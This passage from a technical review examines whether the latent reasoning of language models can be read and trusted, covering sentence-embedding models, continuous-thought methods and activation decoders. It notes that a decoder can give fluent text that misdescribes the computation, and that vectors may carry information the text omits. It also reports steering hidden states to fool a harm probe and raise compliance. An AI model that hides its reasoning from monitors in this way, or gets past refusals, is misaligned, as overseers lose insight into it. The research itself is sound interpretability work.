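The decoded path fits the new roads, and the same codes produce recognisable behaviour at many intersections. The evidence is a set of selected illustrations, but they show that a code can depend on its surroundings and still have a stable meaning, such as a certain kind of turn. For a language model, researchers could insert one code into many unrelated problems, predict its effect from its name, and count how often the prediction is right. Inserting a random code into the same problems would show how often the predicted effect occurs anyway.

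Some later methods give the decoder less information besides the codes. *iCLP* (2025) compresses each written plan into a few codes and trains a decoder to recover the plan from those codes alone. The decoder therefore can't take the plan from the question, and researchers can compare its output with the original plan. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) makes its codes from images of written reasoning and keeps a decoder as an "interpretability module" that reads the sequence of codes. Even if either decoder reconstructs the text well, researchers would still have to change the codes to test whether the language model uses them.

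*Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) describes its learned vectors as a basis of "reasoning strategies", but the model receives weighted mixtures of all of them rather than a single code. As the formula is written, the weights do not depend on the question, so the mixtures are the same for every problem. They might still help the model reason, but they can't show which strategy it chose for a particular problem.

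The codes in *Thinking Without Words* (2026) are new tokens that the model learns to write in place of written reasoning. They have no prior meaning, and no group of texts defines them. Written reasoning guides the early training, but the model later has to produce the tokens from the question alone. A researcher can guess a token's role from the problems in which the model uses it, but would have to replace or move the token to test whether the guess predicts how the answer changes.

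## Sentence embeddings as readable plans

Researchers have to name a learned code because it doesn't correspond to any particular sentence. A sentence embedding is one vector that represents a whole sentence, and it can come with a decoder that turns it back into words. If a language model works in such vectors, researchers can read each step without training a probe or naming groups of texts.

### From a sentence to a vector and back

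*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) describes an encoder and a decoder for sentences in 200 languages. The encoder is a transformer whose token outputs are averaged into one vector of 1,024 numbers, however long the sentence is. The decoder is another transformer that writes a sentence word by word, using only that vector and the words it has already written.

Training mainly rewards translation. Two smaller terms pull translations of the same sentence together and reward the model for restoring a sentence from a corrupted copy:

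loss = translation loss + 0.1 · distance between translations + 0.01 · restoration loss

These weights favour meaning over exact wording. The effect is visible in BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share. A version also trained to copy its input scored 94.6 when it encoded and decoded sentences in the same language, averaged over 200 languages, but it no longer kept translations close together. SONAR scores 32.4, or 41.7 after extra training of the decoder. A single vector can therefore hold nearly all the words of a sentence, but SONAR loses some of them to make languages comparable.

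BLEU also penalises harmless changes. In one example, the round trip changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages", but kept all the names. Like the decoder in *Token Assorted*, SONAR's decoder may fill in missing information itself, as Duquenne and colleagues point out.

### Predicting the next sentence

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, built a language model at Meta that works on SONAR vectors. They split texts into sentences, encoded each one, and trained a transformer f to predict the next vector:

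x̂ₙ = f(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

sentence n = decoder(x̂ₙ)

Because SONAR stays frozen, every step of the Large Concept Model (LCM) has a decoder from the start, and the model can produce a series of vectors before anyone turns them into words.

The simplest version minimises the squared distance between the predicted and true vectors. It does badly because many different sentences can follow the same text. If a story continues equally often with "She won" and "She lost", the best prediction under this loss is the average of the two vectors, which may not match any sensible sentence. Two other versions use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it over 40 steps into one possible next vector. On a coherence measure from 0 to 1, the simplest version scored 0.48 and the diffusion versions scored 0.94 and 0.97.

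Barrault and colleagues also tried planning more than one sentence ahead, using a plan vector for a whole paragraph. They divided their training texts into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences and had the language model Llama-3.1-8B write a topic description for each. Their model learned to predict a vector that marks a paragraph break, then a plan vector for the next paragraph, and then its sentences. Llama-3.1-8B also rated the coherence of the generated texts, which averaged 2.82 out of 5 for this model and 2.74 for a model without plans.

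The difference is statistically significant but small. The model without plans also had no break vectors, so the breaks alone may have helped. The score also doesn't show whether the sentences follow the plan. To test that, researchers could insert a plan vector from another text and check whether the next paragraph switches to that text's topic.

### How far to trust the decoder

Barrault and colleagues measured the round trip on English text with the original SONAR decoder and with a version they trained further on noisy vectors. The table gives the BLEU scores.

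| Decoder | Flores (translation test set) | News | Books | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Trained further | 88.0 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

The scores are much higher than SONAR's average over 200 languages. Some of the improvement from further training may come from practice on similar English texts rather than from the noise.

Long sentences are harder to recover, especially above 250 characters, so Barrault and colleagues split their training texts into pieces of at most 200 characters. However, a cut in the wrong place can produce short fragments that are less robust than the full sentence.

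They then studied how changes to a vector affect the decoded sentence. They took 50 million pieces of text, rescaled each vector x, and mixed it with random noise ε at nine levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9:

x_α = √(1 − α) · x + √α · ε

They compared each decoded text with the original using BLEU and a separate encoder's measure of similarity in meaning. BLEU fell faster than similarity as the noise increased, so the wording changed before the general meaning did. Both scores fell less for the decoder trained on noisy vectors. Sentence length affected the results more with noise than without it.

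Some pieces of text were also much more fragile than others. The most fragile 5% typically contained links, references, identification codes, numbers or a mixture of languages. Short technical phrases could be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. This is a problem for reading plans, since a step such as "multiply 17 by 24" could decode with a wrong number and still look reasonable.

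Even the lowest noise level, α = 0.1, is fairly high, with a weight of 0.95 on the original vector and 0.32 on the noise. The study is therefore better at identifying fragile sentences than at showing the effect of a very small prediction error.

A decoder that tolerates noise also makes interpretation harder, because it gives the same sentence for a wider range of vectors. A reader therefore misses more of the differences between vectors, though the model that predicts the next step still receives them.

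### Training through the frozen decoder

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, keep the sentence vectors but change the training loss. Their model predicts a vector x̂ₙ, and the frozen SONAR decoder uses it to assign a probability to each word of the true next sentence:

loss = −Σ log p(wordᵢ | x̂ₙ, earlier words of the true sentence)

The error signal passes back through the decoder, but training updates only the predictor. This loss penalises errors that make the right words less likely, so it pushes the predictor towards vectors the decoder can use. Squared distance, by contrast, penalises every error in the vector, even one that has no effect on the text.

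The results support this. On children's stories, GPT-4o gave the largest SONAR-LLM a grammar score of 7.1, compared with 3.9 for a diffusion LCM, 2.1 for an LCM trained on squared distance and 9.1 for an ordinary language model. Readers can therefore often spot a badly predicted vector by the broken sentences it produces, but smaller errors are harder to notice.

The loss does not require x̂ₙ to be close to the vector of any real sentence. In principle, the predictor could store extra information in parts of the vector that do not affect the decoder's output. Training creates no incentive for this, because at the next step the model receives the true sentence's vector instead of its own prediction. Training that passed predicted vectors from step to step and rewarded only the final answer would create one.

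Numbers remain a weakness. When Dragunov and colleagues trained the decoder along with the predictor, accuracy at finding exact numbers in long texts rose from 21.6% to 41%. But a decoder trained this way is less useful for reading the vectors independently, because it and the predictor can adapt to each other and drift from the vectors' original meaning.

A newer version of SONAR may reduce the problem. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniSONAR, a new encoder and decoder that also handle code and mathematical expressions. The xCOMET score, which rates translation quality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.817 to 0.878 on translation into English from 200 languages, and from 0.315 to 0.702 on Bible texts in 1,560 languages. These gains can't be attributed to the decoder alone, because the encoder also changed.

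In a search test, which is more relevant to plans, the encoder has to match a sentence with its English translation among near-copies that differ in, for example, a name, a number or a causal relation. The error rate fell from 15.3% to 6.1%, which suggests that the new vectors distinguish such details better. Neither test measures how well the decoder recovers exact English wording or handles an imperfect prediction.

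The OmniSONAR decoder can handle some vectors that did not come from text. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* maps videos into the OmniSONAR space and uses the decoder to describe them. On one set of videos, the descriptions reached a BLEU score of 39.0, compared with 30.0 for earlier vision–language models.

### Whether the words capture the whole step

Every step of an LCM decodes to a readable sentence, but the next step depends on the predicted vector rather than on that sentence. The decoder produces text even when the vector lies away from those of real sentences, and in that case the text may not reflect everything that affects the next step.

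Barrault and colleagues checked part of this by decoding each predicted vector into a sentence and encoding that sentence again. On short stories, the simplest LCM's predictions were on average 0.177 from the true next vector before this round trip and 0.237 after it, so decoding and re-encoding must have moved the vectors by at least 0.06 on average. For one diffusion version, the distance was 0.236 both before and after. The diffusion result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a vector can move a long way without changing its distance from another point. The distance between the predicted vector and its re-encoded copy would be a better measure.

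To find out whether the difference matters to the model, researchers can do the following:

1. Run the model up to some step and save the predicted vector x̂.
2. Decode x̂ into a sentence and encode that sentence as x′.
3. Continue once from x̂ and once from x′, keeping everything else the same, including any random noise.
4. As a control, add a random vector of the same length as x′ − x̂ to x̂, and continue from there.

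If the runs from x̂ and x′ agree, the sentence contains what the model used from that step. If they differ by much more than the random change causes, the sentence left out something the model uses, which may be useful information or a systematic error.

Barrault and colleagues do not continue from x′. In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) ran the main comparison on a different system, without the random control. They adapted GPT-2, a small language model, to reason in sentence vectors, using its own encoder and decoder instead of SONAR. In one mode, the model passes its predicted vector directly to the next step, and in the other it first decodes and re-encodes the vector.

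The experiments used two main kinds of vector. A semantic vector is trained to reproduce its own sentence, as in a SONAR round trip. A contextual vector comes from an encoder that reads the question and the steps so far and is trained to predict the next step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Semantic, re-encoded | Semantic, direct | Contextual, re-encoded | Contextual, direct |
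|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 38.9 | 29.6 | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 28.5 | 27.5 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| Logic (ProsQA) | 83.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 |
| Stacking blocks (Blocksworld) | 32.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 | 70.5 |

The semantic vectors give the cleaner test, because their encoder sees only the decoded sentence and can't add information from the question. The encoder and decoder reproduce at least 98.5% of real sentences exactly, so if the predicted vectors matched those of real sentences, the two modes should give almost the same results. On GSM8K the results differ by 9.3 points, so the predicted vectors must often differ from sentence vectors in ways that affect later steps.

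Re-encoding improves the result here, which suggests that converting the vectors to words mostly removed errors rather than parts of a better plan. Hwang and colleagues also found that the model tolerated added random noise better when it re-encoded each step.

On the logic task, direct vectors did slightly better. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this task benefits from keeping track of several possibilities at once, which may be easier with a vector than with one sentence. Direct continuation also raised accuracy on Blocksworld from 76.3% to 80.8% when the contextual vector was trained to stay close to the semantic one. The decoded sentence may therefore leave out useful content, but ruling out a general effect of changing the vector would require the random control.

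The two modes could also have similar average accuracy while solving different problems or reaching the same answers by different steps. Comparing the next sentence in each pair of runs would be more informative.

In one example from Hwang and colleagues, the decoded chain fails to explain the model's answer. The question asks why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options include "have fun" and "catching fish". The decoded steps describe fishing as an outdoor activity that people do for fun, but the model answers "catching fish". Hwang and colleagues also passed vectors from earlier layers through the decoder, which produced a sentence about fish as a direct source of food. That reason fits the answer better, but it appears in none of the decoded steps. The decoder produced fluent sentences from these earlier layers even though it had not been trained on their vectors, so fluency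 alone does not show that a reading is reliable.

A vector may carry information that is missing from its decoded sentence. Researchers can prevent the model from passing on this extra information by making it re-encode the sentence at every step. SentenceVAE, a 2024 model that Barrault and colleagues discuss, has to do this because its input and output vectors belong to different spaces. Re-encoding takes more computation. On Blocksworld, Hwang and colleagues' model needed about 52 billion operations per problem with re-encoding and 29 billion without it, while ordinary written reasoning needed 59 billion.

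## Hidden reasoning steps in language models

Large Concept Models work with sentence vectors that an existing decoder can turn into text. Other language models reason in hidden vectors that nobody designed to be readable. Researchers call this a latent chain of thought, because the vectors replace the intermediate steps that a model would otherwise write out.

### Feeding vectors back and looping layers

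Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a design called Coconut. An ordinary language model uses its last hidden state h to pick a word, and takes that word's vector as its next input. Coconut skips the word:

ordinary model: next input = vector of the chosen word

Coconut: next input = h

After reading the question, the model produces a fixed number of vectors, called continuous thoughts, and then writes its answer in words. Training starts from written solutions. In stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k steps, and the model learns to write the rest. The loss covers only the remaining text, so training does not require a thought to reproduce the step it replaced.

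The other design loops the same layers before each word. Its best-known example is Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, describe its structure. Two opening layers turn the text into a vector e, four middle layers R update a state s as often as the user chooses, and two closing layers C, the coda, prepare the next word:

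s ← R(s, e), repeated r times

next word = output layer(C(s))

The state s starts as random noise. With r = 16, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers.

A Coconut thought or Huginn's looped state could count as a latent plan state if it holds an intermediate result or a set of possible next steps. But neither model has a separate planner. In Coconut, the same network produces the thoughts and writes the answer. In Huginn, the looped layers perform most of the computation for every word, whether or not the word needs planning.

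### Several next steps in one vector

Hao and colleagues claim that one thought can represent several possible next steps. Their evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they made from statements such as "every lempus is a rorpus". The model has to decide which of two categories something belongs to, and many chains of statements don't lead to the answer.

In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories. Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one thought, made it continue in words, and measured the probability that it would name each category first. "Lempus" was the most likely, at 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which in this puzzle follows from "grimpus", another of the four. The first thought therefore had not limited the model to "lempus". Over the whole test set, the probabilities were also more spread out after the first thought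 than after the second. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which follows all branches one level at a time.

As with HRM's maze drafts, divided probabilities are weak evidence of a search, since the model may just be unsure. The model can also attend to the question while it writes, so the measurement shows what it would write after a thought, not necessarily what the thought contains.

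There is a theoretical case that thoughts can work this way. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) proves a result about an idealised trained model, in which a thought gives each category v a weight λ(v). The next thought gives it the weight

λ′(v) = λ(v) + μ · (sum of λ(u) over all u that lead directly to v)

where μ is a positive number that the model learns. Suppose μ = 1, Alex leads to A and B, and both lead to C. If Alex starts with weight 1, the next thought gives Alex, A and B a weight of 1 each. The one after that gives Alex 1 and A, B and C 2 each. Every branch has advanced without the model choosing between them.

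Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for this in real models and found signs of it only in small ones trained from scratch with thoughts. Removing all thoughts from a fine-tuned GPT-2 left its ProsQA accuracy at 99.0%, and three other fine-tuned models lost at most one percentage point. In models trained from scratch, the same change reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% with two layers and from 95.2% to 53.0% with eight. Part of that drop may have occurred because these models had not been trained to answer that way.

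Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also passed the thoughts of the fine-tuned GPT-2 through its output layer. The final answer dominated from the beginning, whereas in a model that wrote its reasoning, the correct next category dominated until the last step. They conclude that the fine-tuned model finds the answer while it reads the question and then copies it from thought to thought. This doesn't strictly contradict the "lempus" example, since a model may already have the answer and still be unsure which category to write next.

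The original paper contains a similar warning. Hao and colleagues trained versions of the model in the same stages, but replaced the thoughts with a fixed "pause" token or removed them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and includes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for comparison.

| Version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
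| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in between | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Nearly all of the gain on ProsQA comes from the staged training. The thoughts add 10 points over pause tokens on mathematics but almost nothing on ProsQA, the task that provides the evidence for search.

The result also depends on how researchers read a thought. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways across repeated runs. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, one answer had a large lead from the early steps. When they decoded each thought in a separate prompt, both answers kept substantial support until the last step. The thoughts may hold an alternative that the model is no longer likely to choose, or the separate prompt may make the model less certain.

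Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds a model a weighted mixture of word vectors instead of one word. In QwQ-32B, replacing a mixture with its most probable word hardly changed the hidden states (average cosine 0.996). They conclude that the model collapses the mixture to one word within a few layers. But the mixtures were already close to single words, with an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about that of a mixture of 96% one word and 4% another. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would handle an even mixture.

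### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Arithmetic makes decoding easier to check, because the intermediate results are known numbers. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied Coconut and CODI, a related method that trains the hidden steps to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's thoughts, the most probable tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, in the same order as in the written solution.

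They automated this check by taking the ten most probable tokens for each thought, then searching backward from the answer for a complete solution in which the numbers used in each step appeared before its result. Depending on the model, they found a known solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, and less often for wrong answers. With ten tokens per thought, small numbers can easily match by accident, so the natural baseline is how often the search finds the solution to a different problem.

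Dilgren and Wiegreffe also have a method that doesn't need a known solution. It proposes a reasoning step that a thought might represent, changes the problem, and checks whether the decoded tokens change as they should if the thought represents that step. For example, if a thought represents 3 × 10, changing the number of crosswords from 3 to 4 should change the decoded 30 to 40. The method verified a complete solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This check gives better evidence of what a thought represents than a matching number does, but it still doesn't show that the answer depends on the thought.

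Huginn gave less encouraging results. Lu and colleagues told it to answer problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 directly. If Huginn works in steps, the intermediate 6 should become a likely token first and the final 7 later. They tracked the rank of both tokens over 16 loops on 67 problems that Huginn solved, all with single-digit results. Both tokens rose quickly in the first loops, with the final answer generally ahead. In most examples, the two changed places around the sixth loop. This might mean that Huginn revised the answer using the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues leave this open.

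The readings also varied greatly within each loop. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while decoding the same state through the coda gave digits. After the first looped layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda gave words such as "answer". A researcher who used only one method at one layer could conclude either that Huginn was calculating or that its state was meaningless. Like the extra high-level pass used to read HRM, the coda may do some of the solving itself.

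*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In many of the looped models it studied, each layer settles at its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle in every loop. Each loop also tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary model's computation. A reading that swings back and forth between layers would then reflect the layers' different functions rather than a change in the model's conclusion.

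Huginn is a poor model for studying hidden reasoning. It solved only 19% of the one-digit problems, and on GSM8K, going from 4 loops to 32 raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%. When it could write out its reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict scoring. The test may have failed to find hidden steps because Huginn performs few of them.

### Changing and removing the steps

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use their thoughts at all. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or with five Coconut thoughts. In one experiment, they swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so that each model had to answer one question after reasoning about a different one.

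| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Written: answers changed | Thoughts: accuracy before and after | Thoughts: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8, 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9, 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2, 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7, 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2, 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3, 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5, 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4, 71.0 | 23.1 |

Exchanging written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points, while exchanging thoughts lowered it by at most 3.4. Exchanging thoughts still changed up to 23% of answers, but the new answers were right about as often as the old ones.

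They also trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then shifted the hidden states of the reasoning just far enough for the probe to classify a harmful request as harmless. LLaMA 3 8B then complied in 50% of cases when they changed the states of the written reasoning and 5% when they changed the thoughts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%. In a similar experiment, they tried to give the models a cheerful personality and succeeded in 47% to 100% of cases by changing the written reasoning and 4% to 18% by changing the thoughts.

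Zhang and colleagues conclude that thoughts are placeholders, but their experiments support a narrower claim. The models learned to use thoughts on ProntoQA, another set of logic puzzles, and there is little reason to expect useful thoughts on MMLU, where many questions mainly test knowledge. A written chain can also name its answer, so a model that reads a chain it didn't write may copy the wrong letter. In the perturbation experiments, the researchers could usually change many more positions in the written reasoning than in the five thoughts, and neither harmfulness nor cheerfulness is a reasoning step.

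Their evidence of shortcuts has a similar gap. They trained LLaMA 3 8B with Coconut on MMLU questions, about 75% of which had C as the correct answer. About 70% of the model's mistakes were then choices of C, compared with 30% after training on ordinary data. They also added a passage about the correct answer to each training question from HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The model then scored nearly 100% with such passages, 13% without them, and almost 0% when the passage was about a wrong answer.

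These effects are large, but any model could learn such biases from its training data. The model chose the wrong answer favoured by the passage 20% of the time after the first epoch, which used only written reasoning, and nearly 100% of the time from the second epoch, which introduced thoughts. By the end of the second epoch, the model had also received twice as much biased training. Training a model on the same data with written reasoning throughout would show whether the thoughts or the additional training caused the increase.

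Later studies partly confirm that thoughts matter little, especially in logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the thoughts short and found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any of them to reach their usual answers on ProntoQA and ProsQA. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it. On school mathematics, Coconut and CODI needed at least some of their thoughts.

However, they also trained models to answer directly, with hidden thoughts, or with written reasoning, using the same training data for all three. On school mathematics, Coconut then scored at most 0.9 points higher with thoughts than with direct answers. With thoughts, CODI scored 5.9 points higher in GPT-2 and 2.4 points lower in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A model may therefore need its thoughts mainly because it has never learned to answer without them. Training in three modes could also have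 made the models rely less on their thoughts.

Li and colleagues replaced one thought at a time with zeros. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, while on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. The format may explain some of this gap, since a disturbed model is more likely to pick the same one of five options than to produce the same number. The middle thoughts often mattered most, and stronger models changed fewer answers. Li and colleagues also measured how changing one thought affected later ones, and found that thoughts often directly influenced much later thoughts, whereas each step in written reasoning mainly influenced the next. If this is right, reading the thoughts in order as a list of steps could misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

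The clearest evidence that a model uses its hidden steps comes from Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*. At every position, each transformer layer stores a key, which determines how much later positions attend to that position, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Ding and colleagues copied these keys and values from a source problem to a target problem. In the target problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 red balls and 13 in total. In the source problem, she has 11 red balls left. If the hidden steps carry that 11, the model should answer 11 + 8 = 19.

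In a GPT-2 trained with CODI, copying the values stored at the thoughts made the predicted answer rank first among four candidates almost every time, compared with about 25% by chance. Copying only the keys or only the current hidden state had much less effect. Copying from a problem that shared only the final answer was also much less effective, which suggests that the model wasn't just retrieving a finished result. Inserting values from a random problem left the original answer ranked first only 21% of the time, so this model also depends on what its thoughts store.

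In arithmetic with a 1-billion-parameter model, copying from the thoughts always transferred the answer, and copying from the question never did. But in 8-billion-parameter models that could do the tasks, copying from the question worked in 97% to 100% of cases and copying from the thoughts in none. The larger models apparently relied directly on the question. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose models were about the same size, and suggests that a model uses hidden steps when it can't solve the problem without them. The tasks were short synthetic problems, though, and harder ones might make an 8-billion-parameter model use its thoughts too.

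### Decoders that put hidden steps into words

Some systems come with a translator. Heima and SIM-CoT, both from 2025, train an auxiliary decoder that turns hidden steps into text. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, go further with PLaT, which does have a separate planner. The planner produces a series of vectors, each standing for up to eight tokens of a written solution, and a decoder with its own weights puts a vector into words on request. Both train together to minimise

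loss = −Σ log p(token | current plan vector, earlier tokens of the same segment)

The decoder receives neither the question nor the text it has already written for other vectors, so it can't fill in a step from the question, as the decoder in *Token Assorted* could. The text never goes back to the planner, so decoding doesn't change the planner's path.

PLaT's readability comes with lower accuracy. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, PLaT solved 36.2% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 54.6% for CODI and 50.0% for written reasoning. With 128 tries per problem, PLaT found at least one right answer for 80.6% of problems, ahead of CODI at 72.4% but behind written reasoning at 93.2%.

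Wang and colleagues also decoded each plan vector ten times. They got 4.6 different texts per vector on average, of which 4.3 were compatible with a reference solution. The planner follows a single path for each question, so these texts are different wordings or continuations of one vector. A reader who sees one of them can't tell whether it describes what the planner did next.

The training goal makes this problem worse. A decoder trained on human-written steps will produce fluent, human-like steps whatever method the model uses. Suppose the human-written solutions add 98 and 47 column by column, while the model adds 100 to 47 and subtracts 2. The vector only has to contain enough information for the decoder to produce the column version. The decoder's text would then match the reference and give the right result but describe the wrong method. Agreement with the written steps is good evidence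 that the vector contains information about them, which is what the loss rewards, but it is no evidence that the model took them.

An intervention would be more informative. In Carmen's problem, researchers could replace the vector that decodes to "3 × 10 = 30" with the corresponding vector from a version where she solved 4 crosswords, which should decode to "4 × 10 = 40". If the planner uses this step, its answer should change from 70 to 80. If the answer stays at 70, the planner got the crossword time from somewhere else, such as the question, which it can still access. Wang and colleagues leave such tests of causal faithfulness to future work and warn that fluent readings may not describe the computation behind an answer.

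Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on their own GPT-2 version of SIM-CoT. Copying the stored values changed the answer as predicted, so this model can use the content of its hidden steps. Inserting values from random problems did not hurt performance enough to show that the model needs that content. Neither test checked whether the auxiliary decoder's sentences are accurate, which would require comparing each decoded step with the change in the answer.

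*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses a small network to decide from the current hidden state whether the next step should be a word or a vector. Unlike PLaT's readings, these words become inputs to the following steps. The model's reasoning between the words remains in vectors.

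## Turning a language model's activations into text about its plan

PLaT can convert its hidden steps into text because its designers trained a decoder together with the planner. An ordinary language model has hidden states, usually called activations, but no such decoder. A linear probe can detect only what its labels cover, and nobody can list every paragraph a model might write next. Several groups have therefore tried to translate activations into free text, which can mention a topic or step that nobody thought to label.

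### Reading the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a paragraph as planned if someone can decode information about it from the model's activations before the model writes it, whether or not the model uses that information. They had Llama 3.2 3B generate roughly a million texts, saved its residual stream at the breaks between paragraphs, and tried two ways of predicting each following paragraph from the saved activations.

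Continuation ParaScope runs a copy of the model on a context containing only a paragraph break. It replaces the state at that break with the saved state in every layer, then lets the copy generate up to 128 tokens. The copy has no access to the prompt or the earlier paragraphs, so anything it writes about their topic must come from the saved state.

TAE ParaScope trains a linear map W to predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph, which SONAR's decoder then turns into words:

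predicted paragraph = decoder(W · r)

Here r holds what the last 12 of the model's 28 layers added to the residual stream at the break. The table shows how similar various texts are to the paragraph the model actually wrote, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| Text | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Written from an empty context | 0.20 |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 |
| Written after seeing the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
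| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 |
| Written again from the full context | 0.82 |
| The paragraph itself, encoded and decoded with SONAR | 0.94 |

Both methods do about as well as a model that has seen five tokens of the real paragraph. Those tokens may reveal very little. In one randomly selected example, the real paragraph and the Continuation reading both begin "In conclusion, the concept of", but the real one is about meritocracy and the reading is about nothingness. The Continuation method also has an advantage because the final layer's state at the break already determines the probabilities for the first word.

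The empty context is a weak baseline. The state at a break reflects the preceding text, including a prompt that describes the topics to cover, so a reading could score well above 0.20 just by identifying the document's subject. A fairer baseline would train the same linear map on an embedding of the prompt and the preceding paragraph, to measure how much the activations add.

### Right subject, wrong details

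Pochinkov and colleagues also had a language model grade the readings. TAE ParaScope's readings were on at least a related subject, as history is to archaeology, in 76% of cases, compared with 43% for Continuation ParaScope, 51% for a model that had seen ten real tokens, and 4% for the empty context. Continuation ParaScope did better on details backed by some supporting facts, matching them in 15% of cases compared with 3% for TAE ParaScope. A paragraph regenerated from the full context matched them in 79%.

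In another of the random examples, the model wrote about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. TAE ParaScope described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne celebrating its 35th anniversary. Continuation ParaScope produced a template with blanks for the year, the place and even the field. The blanks are less misleading than the invented city because a reader can see that something is missing.

We can't tell from this example whether decoding lost "Toronto" or the model had not yet settled on a city. Researchers could find out by having the model write the paragraph many times from the same context. If it nearly always wrote "Toronto", then "Cologne" would be a decoding error, but if the city varied, the model had probably not settled on one.

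Results for whole documents were weaker. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from the model's state just after the prompt to the SONAR vector of an outline of the coming text. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the decoded outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. When the real outline was about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis*, the decoded one was about dinosaurs. When it was about student loans, the decoded one repeated "Increased Expenditure" a dozen times.

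They suggest that such a small model may not plan a whole document, or that a linear map can't find the plan. SONAR may also be part of the problem, because it is built for sentences and handles long ones poorly. Encoding and decoding the real outlines would have shown how much information SONAR loses. Even the subject matches are weak evidence of planning, since the prompt already describes the subject.

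### When the next topic appears

Pochinkov and colleagues tested when information about the next paragraph arises in Gemma-2-9B by applying the Continuation method to the tokens around a paragraph break. The two paragraphs had different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers conclude that the model mostly prepares one paragraph at a time.

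This may underestimate what the model holds before the break. The method shows what a copy would write next, and a copy that starts mid-sentence will probably finish the current topic first. When the researchers inserted an artificial break five tokens early, similarity to the second paragraph was already 0.45. The model could therefore move to the next topic as soon as a break appeared, either by using a stored plan or by attending to the earlier text.

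Pochinkov and colleagues also built mixed states, with the lower layers from a text about to turn to kidney disease and the upper layers from one about to turn to monster trucks. The layers 60% to 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on which topic the copy wrote about. This experiment changes a state, but only in a copy with an empty context. In the original run, the model can also attend to the prompt, so it may not need the information at the break. The researchers leave open how much the model depends on the signals they decode.

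### Changing a planned rhyme

Rhyming couplets provide better evidence of use, because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that splits the model's computation into features. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit" instead.

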